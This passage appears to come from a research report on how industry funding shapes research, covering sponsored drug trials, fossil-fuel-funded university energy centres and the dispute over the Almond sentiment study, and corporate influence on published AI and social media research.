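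Most of this gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and it shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had picked favourable doses, trial lengths or patients, although some choices may have gone unrecorded. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register their trials in advance. Other rules and practices changed in the same period, so registration may not explain all of the decrease.

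### Money without control

Companies that sponsor drug trials usually do more than fund them. They and their contractors typically design the trial, analyse the data and draft the paper, even when professors are listed as authors. Sismondo reports that about 70–75% of what drug companies spend on trials goes to contract research organisations, which run trials for clients, rather than to independent researchers.

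*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen, Lundh and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of commercial funding separately from that of funder influence over the trial. It combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials, grouped into 264 sets by treatment question. Overall, commercially funded trials did not report significantly larger benefits than other trials, but the results differed by what the studies had measured. Studies that recorded only whether a trial had commercial funding found no exaggeration. In studies that assessed whether the funder could have influenced the trial, trials open to such influence exaggerated benefits by 12% on average, with an interval from 3% to 21%.

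The team wanted other researchers to confirm this result, which differs from earlier findings. It is also hard to reconcile with the much larger gap Oostrom found, though Oostrom studied only psychiatric drugs and included many trials from before trial registration. Sismondo thinks industry funding should count as a risk of bias in its own right. Lima and colleagues call that misguided and would judge each trial by its comparisons, outcomes and wording. The evidence from Nejstgaard and colleagues favours asking instead whether the funder had any control over the study.

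By that test, the Cochrane ratio of 1.27 probably overstates the risk to papers that an institute funds from pooled fees. It is a better guide to projects in which a member's staff help design the tests, supply the data or comment on a draft.

### Trials with mixed funding

An institute that combines public and company money might hope that the public money keeps its research honest. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) provide a rough test in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. They judged from the abstracts of the 600 most cited trials published from 2019 onwards whether each conclusion favoured a product that a company had paid to test.

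Of the 303 trials that industry funded alone, 279 (92%) favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 85 (80%) of the 106 that it funded in part.

Public money may have caused the difference, since a public funder can insist on a tougher comparison or on independent statisticians. But the two groups of trials may also have addressed different questions. A company will readily pay the whole cost of a late-stage trial it expects to succeed, while a public agency may be more likely to join when the answer is uncertain. Siena and colleagues did not adjust this comparison for differences between the trials.

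Their published counts allow two rough checks on the 12-point gap between the groups. Covid-19 trials favoured sponsors less often than others (79% against 90%) and made up 23% of the mixed group but only 8% of the industry-only group, which would account for less than two percentage points of the gap. Trials that did not assign patients to treatments at random favoured the sponsor 98% of the time and were more common in the mixed group, so they should have raised its figure. Neither factor explains the gap, so mixed funding may offer real protection. However, the researchers didn't record how promising each drug looked beforehand, and that could matter more than either factor.

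Both percentages are probably higher than they would be for all trials, because successful drugs tend to attract more citations than failed ones. The percentages also include many drugs that work.

Research on drinks shows a similar pattern. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a comparison of studies of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 interventional studies funded entirely by industry reached an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did. The comparison has a similar weakness, though. Those 19 included both studies with mixed funding and studies with no industry money, so it can't show whether mixed funding helps.

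In these studies, public and company money is also mixed within a single project, where a public funder can see the plan and object to it. A government that gives an institute a core grant may never look at the design of a particular evaluation. Partnerships such as Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative, which pools public and company contributions across many projects, are a closer match to such an institute.

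### Which questions companies pay for

Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney searched for studies of industry influence on research agendas in every field and found 36 published up to September 2017. That was fewer than half as many papers as Cochrane had collected on the results of drug and device studies alone. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises the 36 studies.

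Nineteen of the studies sorted research topics by sponsor and found that companies tend to fund work on things they can sell. Drug and device makers fund research on drugs and devices, and food companies fund research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise. Seven studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. The documents recorded plans to build research agendas that would support a company's policy positions and protect it from lawsuits, and to spread those agendas through conferences and committees. The other ten drew on researchers' accounts of their experiences. The researchers' views on what role industry should play tended to match whether they accepted its money.

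The company documents are the best evidence of intent, but they come from industries with unusually damaging products, often because a court forced their release. The topic counts show that company money goes to different questions, but not that it draws researchers away from other work. An exercise study that exists only because Coca-Cola paid for it does not directly reduce research on sugar, but it would do so if it took up the time of a professor who would have studied sugar, or changed what the field thinks is worth studying.

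The clearest figures come from food research. Akl and Khamis report that, in one analysis, 40% of food-industry projects concerned physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food. Only two funders, Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre belonging to Mars, had published enough detail to analyse, so the figures may not represent the industry. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, by Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues, had a better comparison group. It classified trials of nutrition treatments for obesity by topic and funder. According to a summary in *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* (Grundy, Imahori and colleagues, 2023), industry-sponsored trials were more likely than others to alter specific nutrients instead of people's eating habits or whole diets.

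The Center for Indoor Air Research, which five American tobacco companies funded, is the closest example to a membership institute. Lisa Bero, a co-author of both the Cochrane and the Sydney reviews, described it at the National Academies workshop. The centre funded a large body of peer-reviewed research on questions such as whether carpet fumes are harmful and whether office plants improve the air. It also funded a smaller set of projects without peer review, which dealt with second-hand smoke and appeared in court cases. A reader who checked only the peer-reviewed papers would have found little wrong with their quality. Unlike Vector's banks, retailers and chip makers, the centre's members all sold the same harmful product.

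Companies sometimes fund work on harm. Grundy and colleagues found 156 papers whose authors had declared funding from, or ties to, Canadian cannabis companies. Of the 72 papers about cannabis, ten covered safety, including impaired driving and drug interactions. Another ten covered using cannabis to reduce harm from opioids and other substances, and about 16 covered using it as a treatment. Without a matching set of papers by researchers with no such ties, nobody can tell whether ten is high or low.

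Rules on access can also make researchers dependent on companies, as in the cannabis case. Canadian regulations don't allow researchers to run clinical trials with cannabis bought in shops, so they have to get it from producers. AI researchers can test a public chatbot without its developer's help, but they need that help to study usage records or unreleased models.

### What biomedical research studies and neglects

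Another approach is to compare what a whole field studies with what people need, regardless of who funded each paper. In *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020) compared the number of papers from 2010 to 2014 on each of 134 diseases with the disease's burden, measured in years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. Diseases that most affect rich countries, such as breast cancer and Alzheimer's, accounted for 13% of the world's burden and 34% of the papers. Diseases found almost only in poorer countries, such as malaria, accounted for 14% of the burden and 4% of the papers. Relative to burden, the first group received about ten times as much research.

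The team then looked at papers that 23 large drug companies had written or funded. They had expected public research to fill the gaps that companies left, but public and company research had a very similar focus. The team thought it plausible that companies shape public research by funding part of it and by influencing public decisions. However, rich countries produce nearly 80% of the papers, and their governments and drug companies both have reasons to concentrate on the diseases of their own citizens, so the similarity would appear even if neither had influenced the other. It still weakens the assumption that an institute with only public money would turn to neglected subjects.

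*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* (Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues, 2021) examined 95,415 papers published from 1999 to 2018 in the 30 biomedical journals with the highest impact factors. About 40% of the most common phrases came from molecular and cell biology and 15% from cancer research. At most 1% concerned microbes or the environment, and work on prevention or the social causes of disease was almost absent. Large drug companies also became better connected through co-authorship. The five in the network of leading institutions had 15 direct links in the first decade, and the five in the second decade had 32.

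Testoni and colleagues concluded from this overlap that drug companies help to set the field's agenda. Their data support a weaker claim, because the team didn't examine funding and co-authorship doesn't show who proposed a topic. Six of the 30 journals specialise in cancer. The count also left out single words, so "breast cancer" would have been counted but "malaria" on its own would not. These choices probably exaggerate the neglect of infectious disease, though they can hardly account for all of it.

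Testoni and colleagues list three earlier works that argued commercial ties had not significantly distorted university agendas, including one by Pablo D'Este and Markus Perkmann on why academics work with industry. They object that all previous research on the question relied on surveys, interviews or case studies, and that researchers may not notice what has shaped their choices. The same objection applies to surveys that did find a skew. Whether a study finds a skew also depends partly on what it compares industry research with. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found that drug companies' research had no unusual focus compared with public research, but that both were badly skewed relative to the burden of disease.

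### Registers, shared outcomes and disclosure in AI

Reviewers can detect sponsorship effects in medicine because trials are well documented. Registers list trials before they start, so reviewers can notice when one goes unpublished. Trials of the same condition often measure the same outcomes, so reviewers can compare their results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting trials, recommends that authors name every funder and describe its role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting.

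AI evaluations mostly lack these safeguards. If an institute tests 20 models and publishes results for 12, outsiders usually have no list that would reveal the other eight. Popular benchmarks partly serve as common outcomes, but Vector's evaluation team found that different groups can get different scores on the same benchmark. Disclosure is also uneven. Some researchers have published work on social media without declaring their ties to the companies.

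Methods of favouring a sponsor carry over from medical research to AI research more easily than the safeguards against them. An evaluator can favour a sponsor without falsifying any numbers, by comparing the sponsor's new model with a rival's old one or by reporting an average score that hides failures on the few dangerous tasks.

Repeating a drug trial takes years and millions of dollars, but an outsider with the code and test questions can often rerun an AI evaluation in days if the model is still available. Oostrom's method would therefore suit AI well. A researcher could collect tests of the same pair of models on the same benchmark, sort them by funder, and see whether a developer's model does better when the developer funded the test. Such a study would need material like Vector's published code and model answers.

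A register would do less about agenda effects, but it could provide a full list of topics and funders, which is all that the simpler agenda studies require. Measuring how much research each subject deserves would be harder. Health researchers can compare the number of papers on malaria with the years of life lost to it, but AI has no comparable measure of the harm from biased lending, unsafe agents or unfair pricing. A count of an institute's papers could therefore show that research on one of these subjects had shrunk, but not how much research it deserved.

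## Text analysis of university energy centres

University energy centres resemble AI institutes more closely than drug trials do, and they write reports that policymakers use. According to *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues, 2024), a US Senate committee heard testimony on a 2011 report from MIT's energy centre, funded by the fossil fuel industry. Because the centres' reports are public, researchers can search the text for signs of the funders' interests even where the funding records aren't available.

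### Membership at the MIT Energy Initiative

The MIT Energy Initiative, founded in 2006, coordinates energy research across the university. Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* reports, citing a spokesperson, that the initiative has raised more than US$1 billion since then, about 45% of it from oil and gas companies. At the Vector Institute, all industry partners together provided 25% of revenue in 2024–25.

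A student group, MIT Energy Club (2007), posted the early fees on its blog. BP, the first founding member, was committing US$25 million.

| Membership level, 2007 | Yearly fee (US$) | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | 5,000,000 | Five years |
| Sustaining | 1,000,000 | Five years |
| Associate | 100,000 | Five years |
| Affiliate | 5,000 | None |

The MIT Energy Initiative's *Membership* lists the current membership tiers but not their prices. The tiers now include one for startups and a consortium, the Future Energy Systems Center, whose members jointly fund studies of the whole energy system. Depending on their tier, members can issue their own call for proposals to MIT researchers, sponsor graduate fellows or help shape the consortium's research.

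Founding and sustaining members of the MIT Energy Initiative each have a seat on its governing board, which is also the program committee for its seed fund for early-stage research. This gives them a say over which proposals win, but the fund had granted only US$29.8 million by the end of fiscal 2025, about 3% of everything the initiative has raised.

Members probably have more influence when staff match companies with professors. The MIT Energy Initiative's *External Advisory Board Briefing Book* (2025) describes meetings, workshops and events at which staff learn what interests members. Staff then start projects with faculty "where we find a match between capabilities and member interest". A professor whose subject interests no member gets no project by this route, even though nobody has refused them.

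In fiscal 2025 the initiative had 38 members and launched 69 projects worth US$21.8 million, funded by members and donors. Electric power received the most, US$9.16 million (42%), and other projects covered carbon management, low-carbon fuels and energy storage. An energy centre with oil and gas members can therefore do plenty of research on other kinds of energy. The director told the initiative's advisers that its industry funding had held up while federal priorities shifted. Some of this research might not have happened without members.

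### Scoring a million sentences

Douglas Almond, an economist at Columbia University, and two colleagues tested whether fossil fuel funding shows up in what energy centres write. Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, studied 26 centres in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. They worked in four steps:

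1. They sorted the centres by the main donors named in public sources such as websites and reports. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, the MIT Energy Initiative and Stanford's Precourt Institute for Energy had received especially large sums from oil and gas companies.
2. They extracted sentences that mentioned particular energy sources, such as natural gas, solar or wind. This produced 1,168,194 sentences.
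3. They scored each sentence with VADER, a program that measures how positive or negative a piece of text is.
4. They compared the scores by energy source and by type of centre, and also compared the centres with industry and environmental groups.

VADER has a list of words, each with a score. It adds up the scores of the words in a sentence, adjusting for negation and emphasis, and converts the total, x, to a number between −1 and +1 with the formula x / √(x² + 15). A score above 0.05 normally counts as positive and a score below −0.05 as negative.

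The fossil-funded centres wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy. Their sentences about gas were as positive as those of the American Gas Association, a trade body that promotes it. Centres that depended less on fossil fuel money wrote more positively about solar and hydropower than about gas. The fossil-funded centres' reports and tweets were also more positive when they named a company that funded the centre.

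Almond and colleagues chose gas because its role in climate policy is disputed. Gas produces less carbon dioxide and local pollution than coal when burned, but it is mostly methane, a strong greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. They don't claim to have shown that the money caused the difference. Oil and gas companies may have given to centres that already favoured gas, the selection effect that Holman and Bruner modelled.

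### The rebuttal from Columbia

Jason Bordoff, the founding director of the Columbia centre, and Geoffrey Heal, another Columbia professor, published a detailed criticism. They have an interest in the outcome, but readers can check many of their objections against the examples they include.

Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, object mainly that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, whatever the mood is about. When they entered "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas", VADER gave it a strongly positive score of 0.735.

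The score comes from VADER's word list, which gives "happy" 2.7 points and "natural" 1.5, and the total of 4.2 points converts to 0.735. Any mention of natural gas therefore adds points, and "natural" alone is enough for a score of 0.36. This is why VADER rated "Roughly half of buildings use natural gas for heating" as positive. It gave 0.56 to a line stating that a scholar was director of global natural gas markets at the Center on Global Energy Policy, because the list also counts "energy" as positive.

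The bonus raises gas's score relative to wind or hydropower at every centre, whoever funds it, so a finding that one group of centres wrote more warmly about gas than about renewables means little by itself. But the bonus is the same for all centres, so it doesn't readily explain why gas scored above hydropower at the fossil-funded centres and below it at the others.

Bordoff and Heal also found that about a third of the 1,556 Columbia "sentences" on natural gas were actually tables, page headers, reference titles or two columns of text run together. VADER scored almost 80% of these fragments as positive. Five of the ten highest-scoring items came from figures, tables, a footnote or an appendix. By Bordoff and Heal's figures, removing the fragments would only lower the share of positive items from 68% to about 62%.

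Switching to ChatGPT made a much bigger difference. Bordoff and Heal asked it to identify the sentiment towards natural gas in each of the same 1,556 items.

| Columbia items mentioning natural gas | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

ChatGPT rated most of the Columbia text neutral about gas, with about twice as many positive sentences as negative ones. These ratings don't show whether Columbia differs from other centres, because the response reports them only for Columbia. The gap that Almond and colleagues found would disappear if ChatGPT also rated 24% of the other centres' sentences positive, but if it rated 10% of them positive, the gap would remain and would have been measured with a better tool.

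### Different subjects, different tone

Columbia's centre studies energy markets, security and foreign policy as well as climate change, whereas many of the centres in the comparison group concentrate on climate and sustainability. Almond and colleagues also compared the centres with the United Nations' climate science panel, the Environmental Defense Fund and a trade body for renewable energy. Bordoff and Heal argue that a report on gas pipelines between Russia and China will naturally discuss gas differently from a report on emissions. They would have preferred comparisons with bodies such as Harvard's Belfer Center, which covers similar subjects.

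A hypothetical example shows how much subject matter alone could affect a centre's score. Suppose that at every centre, 70% of sentences about gas and foreign policy score as positive, compared with 40% of sentences about gas and emissions. A centre that devotes 80% of its gas sentences to foreign policy and the rest to emissions would score 64% positive overall, while a centre with the reverse split would score 46%. The gap is 18 points, although the two centres are equally positive about each subject.

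Bordoff and Heal cite Columbia's work on Russia's gas cuts to Europe after it invaded Ukraine, but this example doesn't support their argument, because the cuts came in 2022 and the Columbia reports in the study end in December 2020. Their general point stands, because the centre did publish on gas and foreign policy in the period studied, including a 2018 report on how American gas exports affected Russian policy.

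Bordoff and Heal go further and say that differences in research focus have nothing to do with funding, but their evidence doesn't establish that. A company may prefer to fund a centre that treats gas as a matter of security and trade, and the money may then help that centre grow faster than one that studies methane leaks. According to Hiltner and colleagues, the anthropologist Bret Gustafson counted 82 publications from fossil-fuel-sponsored energy centres at Rice and Oxford, of which 74 dealt with financial markets, geopolitical disputes or security and five with renewable energy. Without a similar count from unsponsored centres, these figures can't show that sponsors caused the imbalance. They do suggest that comparing tone while holding the subject constant could miss the most important effect of the money.

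### Oil, coal and wind

The study's results for other fuels are harder to explain simply as bias. Bordoff and Heal's *Comments on Almond et al*, a shorter version they submitted to the journal, points out that centres with less fossil fuel money were more favourable to oil than the fossil-funded ones. Most of the oil and gas companies that support energy centres earn far more from oil than from gas. Bordoff's *Statement to Columbia Committee on Research Funding from Fossil Fuel Companies* reports that the Columbia centre was less favourable to oil, coal, solar and hydropower than centres without such funding, and more favourable to gas and wind.

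The study would have been a stronger test if it had stated in advance which fuels the funders wanted praised. A defender could argue that industry funding would encourage centres to write favourably about gas and unfavourably about coal, because the industry has promoted gas as a cleaner replacement for coal. That explanation fits the results for oil and wind less well, and an explanation chosen after seeing the scores is weak evidence.

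The finding about company names avoids some of these problems, since it compares mentions of funders with mentions of other companies. But a centre may name a funder to thank it or to announce a joint event, which isn't the same as judging its business favourably. The Columbia data included acknowledgement pages, one of which scored 0.89.

Bordoff and Heal posted a longer paper, *Response to Nature Climate Change Study*, in September 2025, according to their summary page. Almond and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, and nobody appears to have published a re-analysis of all 26 centres with a better tool. A faculty committee at Columbia met both Almond and Bordoff before it reported in June 2026. The committee took no position on the methods, but treated the study by Almond and colleagues as an illustration of the risk of real and perceived bias that comes with large amounts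 of fossil fuel money (Columbia University, 2026).

The difference in tone between fossil-funded centres and the others may therefore be real, but its size is unknown and its cause is untested. The number of sentences makes the result look more certain than it is, because sentences from one centre share authors, subjects and house style. Only a few centres received very large oil and gas donations, so something unusual about one of them could change the whole result.

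### Gifts that leave no trace

Almond and colleagues also found that only 23% of the reports that the MIT, Columbia and Stanford centres published from 2009 to 2020 named their funders, a result that doesn't depend on VADER. A policymaker who read one of the others would have had to look elsewhere to learn that oil and gas companies supported the centre.

Part of the reason is how companies give the money. Columbia's centre takes most corporate money as general-purpose gifts, then pools it and spends it as it chooses. Oil and gas companies provided roughly 15% of its funding in fiscal 2025. Bordoff defends this arrangement, saying that donors receive no research product in return and scholars choose their own topics. Most of the gifts pay salaries, and the centre collects similar amounts from many companies so that no single one becomes too important. In 2021, two professors from other universities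 reviewed the centre. They interviewed dozens of faculty and students and had no concerns about funders' influence on its agenda or conclusions. Like the surveys of researchers, their review could have missed projects that nobody proposed.

Columbia's committee, by contrast, judged that general-purpose gifts carry a greater risk of conflicts of interest than sponsored projects. The university reviews sponsored projects for conflicts, and researchers normally name the sponsor in the resulting papers. Neither safeguard routinely applies to pooled gifts, because they aren't tied to a particular project. The committee advised against banning fossil fuel money, but recommended that the centre state on its home page that it receives such money and link every paper to a list of its donors.

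Bordoff and the committee raise different concerns, and both are reasonable. Unrestricted money gives a company less power to pick a topic, but it also makes any remaining influence harder to see. Vector appears to treat its company payments as unrestricted, so it faces the same trade-off.

University-wide averages can also hide how concentrated industry funding is. Fossil fuel companies provided 0.1% of Columbia's sponsored research funding over five years and about 3% of its gifts for research and other academic work, and most of that money went to one centre.

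### Few studies and closed records

Hiltner and colleagues searched for everything written in English on the fossil fuel industry's ties to universities and found 35 publications from 2003 to 2023. Only 14 were academic, and the other 21 were reports by campaign groups, students and faculty. In a database of journal articles, about 14,000 abstracts mentioned funding together with bias or conflicts of interest. Seven of these also mentioned fossil fuels, and most of the seven were irrelevant. Similar searches for tobacco, drugs or food and drink found hundreds of abstracts.

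The review is by critics of the industry who describe universities as a vehicle for obstructing climate policy. Many of the reports it covers compile examples of company ties, which can show that the ties exist but not how often they change research. Hiltner and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of causation is limited.

They attribute the shortage of stronger studies to secrecy. Energy centres declined Almond's requests for data on their funding. An alumni group contacted 104 departments, institutes and schools at Harvard, and 12 disclosed whether they took fossil fuel money. Emily Eaton, a co-author of the review, spent more than three years trying to learn who funded fossil fuel and climate research at her university in Regina, Canada, and how much they paid. She got the records in 2021, after a court ruled against the university.

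Records can reveal a company's role in research that the tone of the published report can't. A freedom of information request produced emails between the coal company TransAlta and a public health professor in Alberta who had reported that coal plants did not harm local residents' health. The emails showed that the company had helped to assign, review and publicise the research, and that the professor had asked it for comments on drafts.

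Topic counts can also mislead if they cover only company-funded research. Laurie Adkin, a political scientist, studied energy and environmental science researchers at the universities of Alberta and Calgary who held Canadian federal grants. She found that 52% worked on subjects related to fossil fuels and 15% on renewable energy, biofuels or energy efficiency. Public funders had set priorities close to the local industry's, so comparing publicly and privately funded projects in Alberta might have shown little difference even if companies had shaped both.

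### Measuring an AI institute

A similar study of AI institutes should compare institutes that do the same kind of work. Vector, Mila and Amii make a reasonable set, because they share a federal funder but have different members. Comparing Vector with a campaign group that studies only the harms of AI would repeat the mistake in the energy study. Three institutes are too few for a firm statistical result, so researchers would need to follow each one over time and record when important members joined or left.

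Readers who don't know who the members are should measure topics before tone. They could sort each institute's papers, reports and events by subject, and count how many deal with safety, evaluation, harms in use or effects on jobs. The count should include the institute's self-published reports, since energy centres put much of their policy advice there. It should also include work funded by public grants, because members could influence that too.

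Tone is worth comparing only between papers on the same subject. For example, two evaluations of AI agents might describe the same failure as a minor limitation or as a reason not to use the product. The comparison would have to measure the attitude towards a named product and exclude acknowledgements and page headers. A word list like VADER's would be a poor choice because it counts "intelligence" as positive and "harm" as negative, so routine mentions of artificial intelligence would look like praise and a paper on preventing harm would look like criticism.

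The ChatGPT ratings suggest that language models are better at this task, but using them to study AI institutes can create a conflict of interest. In the energy study, ChatGPT's developer had no obvious stake in how Columbia wrote about gas. Google, however, is a top-tier Vector sponsor, so a researcher who used Google's model to judge Vector's reports on Google's products would be relying on one of the companies under study. Researchers could reduce that risk by using models from several developers and checking a sample of the ratings against those of human readers who don't know which institute wrote the text.

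## Comparisons of published AI research

Nobody appears to have sorted an AI institute's papers by subject and compared them with its list of members. Researchers have compared larger bodies of published work by who employs the authors, who funds the papers or which companies the authors have dealt with. These measures show what companies choose to study and where their money and contacts appear, but they don't directly identify membership fees.

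### What companies and universities publish

Ilan Strauss and three colleagues compared five AI companies with six American universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington. The team worked in four steps:

1. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025, from the open database OpenAlex and from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.
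2. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "benchmarking", then had a language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.
3. They had a language model put each of these papers into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or ethics and bias.
4. They shared the credit for each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper.

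| | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, after sharing credit | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Share on safety and reliability | 16% | 12% |
| Share on high-risk uses and problems | 4% | 6% |
| Papers on misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Papers on medical settings | 9 | 53 |
| Papers on finance | 9 | 36 |
| Papers on hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 28 |
| Average citations per paper | 78 | 22 |

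Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did. Counting joint papers in full instead of splitting the credit also puts companies ahead. But companies wrote mostly about alignment and testing, while universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

The high-risk group covers medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright, advertising and hiring, audits, and errors such as hallucinations, in which a model invents facts. Errors are the only large subject in this group that made up a bigger share of company papers than of university papers. Without errors, the group accounts for about 3% of company papers and 5% of university papers. Developers gain from research that stops their chatbots from inventing facts, because it improves the product. They gain much less from studies of how people use chatbots to spread false stories.

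The team found the high-risk papers by keyword, and many of them are not about risk. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers also counted as safety research. A paper on a tool that summarises notes for clinicians would count as high-risk, and several of the universities have medical schools that might produce such papers. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what universities generally study rather than what companies avoid.

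The study also covers only what companies publish. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company might be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Its unpublished work could have a different balance.

The study compares employers rather than funders, which is its main limit as evidence on membership funding. If Google pays for a Stanford professor's paper, the paper counts as university research. The figures are at most a guide to what AI developers might request from an institute. If members directed 10% of an institute's budget and divided it among subjects as the five companies do, while the institute divided the rest as the universities do, safety's share would rise from 12% to 12.4% and the share for high-risk subjects would fall from 6% to 5.8%. Most of Vector's members buy AI rather than develop it, so their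 requests could look quite different.

### Before and after release

Strauss and colleagues are most concerned about the shortage of research on the deployment stage. Their sample contained only about six company papers and 16 university papers on behaviour such as persuasion and flattery, and none on addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them. Only four papers covered the moderation and filtering systems that companies put around a model once it is on sale.

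University researchers also neglect AI systems in use. When the team used two language models to classify papers on testing and evaluation, only around 15–35% dealt substantively with such systems, and the share was roughly the same for companies and universities. The estimate is rough because both models left many papers unclassified, but it suggests that an evaluation group without company money wouldn't automatically study AI in use.

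One reason is that developers can see what people type, where their systems fail and how often users return, while outsiders work from press reports of incidents and a few public collections of conversations. Companies also have a legal reason to keep their logs private, since the logs could reveal bias or privacy leaks. Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics limited samples and giving accredited auditors deeper access, with legal protection for companies that share.

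An institute's members could supply some of this data. A bank that uses an AI agent, for example, has records of what the agent did, which a government grant cannot buy. But the same legal risk would discourage the bank from sharing them.

Strauss and colleagues trace the emphasis on alignment partly to the view that the danger lies in the model itself and that unlikely catastrophes are the greatest concern. They believe this view spread from companies into universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Stanford HAI. Because HAI also has company members, a shift towards alignment there could come from either this view or corporate funding. Researchers who think catastrophic risks deserve priority would dispute that the emphasis is a fault.

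Company research may be shifting towards how people use AI. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on the views of experts in AI safety and ethics, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI focused until very recently on what their systems can do rather than on how people use them, but it cites newer company studies of users. Strauss's data end in March 2025, so they would not include most of those studies.

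### Funding named in conference papers

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, by Max Martin Gnewuch and three colleagues at the University of Göttingen, examines who funded AI papers instead of who employed their authors. It covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences in Scopus, a database that records the funders thanked in each paper's acknowledgements. The researchers identified the companies among 78,333 funder names by checking the more common names by hand and matching the rest by computer.

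Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, but the share fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that companies had begun to bypass conferences, for example by releasing reports about new models on their own websites. The data end in 2022, so they miss nearly everything published since ChatGPT appeared late that year.

| Funder named, 2018–2022 | Papers | Median citations |
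|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 |
| Public or non-profit body | 25,190 | 44 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 |

Papers with company funding received about twice as many citations as papers with other funding. Companies may choose strong researchers, and their money often comes with computing power or with software that other people use and cite. The team also reports that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% of those with other funders. This comparison is misleading because a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to qualify, while one with a public or non-profit funder needed 893. The thresholds differ because the team calculated each percentage by dividing the group's h5-index, the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each, by its number of papers.

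The link between funding and citations is also weaker than the team suggests. They found a correlation of 0.133 and took it to mean that funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than papers in general did. Gnewuch and colleagues call this insularity, but papers with public funding and papers with no funding favoured citing their own group even more. Company-funded papers also drew on a slightly narrower range of subjects. Their ten most-cited fields received 77% of their citations, compared with 75% for papers with other funders and 72% for papers with none. These differences are small, and the study didn't separate safety research from other work, so it shows where company money is but gives little evidence of how that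 money affects the research agenda.

The team counted a funder as a company only if it was neither public nor non-profit, so membership fees would go uncounted even where authors thank their institute. The Vector Institute, for example, is a non-profit, so a paper whose author thanked it would count as free of company money even if fees from Google and the banks had helped to pay for the work. None of the three categories covers papers with both public and company funding, which is the case that matters most for an institute.

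Funding acknowledgements can also miss papers by company employees. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) took a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, one of the ten conferences, and found that 44 had at least one author at a company. Company laboratories have little reason to acknowledge their own funding, so some of their papers are probably in Gnewuch's unfunded group.

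Aitken and colleagues also sorted the sample by type of work. Eleven of the 50 purely academic papers analysed how existing systems behave, compared with five of the 44 with a company author. Companies produced more new datasets and models. Only three papers in the sample dealt with ethics, too few to compare.

Aitken and colleagues found that some 87 of the 100 papers used a pre-trained model, and that companies had made nearly all of those models. A professor with no company funding may therefore still have to study the systems that companies release. Aitken and colleagues say this result doesn't prove that companies have captured the field.

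### Company ties in social media research

The best evidence of an agenda effect in the technology sector comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for links between the 1,210 authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, which all own social media platforms. They counted funding, employment and papers written with company staff as links if these fell within the three to five years for which the journal asks authors to declare their interests, and they checked every funding and employment link by hand.

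In 49% of the articles, at least one author had a tie that the journal's rules covered, with a margin of error of about six points. Only 20% showed a company link anywhere in the text. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a competing interest.

To compare topics, the team grouped articles that cited the same earlier work into five clusters of 31 to 82 articles. If company ties were unrelated to topic, about half the articles in each cluster should have had such a tie. That was roughly true for mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks. But ties were unusually common in the cluster on why people share misinformation, which included many experiments with false headlines, and rare in the cluster on platform dynamics.

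The difference matters because the first subject draws attention to users and the second to the product. The misinformation cluster also had nearly twice as many articles, but about half as many citations per article. Research that suits the companies could therefore reach the public because there is more of it, even if other scientists find it less useful.

This study addresses the question more directly than the AI studies do. It measures both research topics and industry ties, including ties that authors did not disclose. It compares academics who publish in the same journals, whereas Strauss and colleagues compare academics with company staff. Three months earlier, in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman's team had expressed concern that companies would steer research towards users' choices and away from platform design. The energy study had no such prediction,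 although Bak-Coleman's team may already have been working on the data when it made its own.

### Why the topic gap doesn't prove cause

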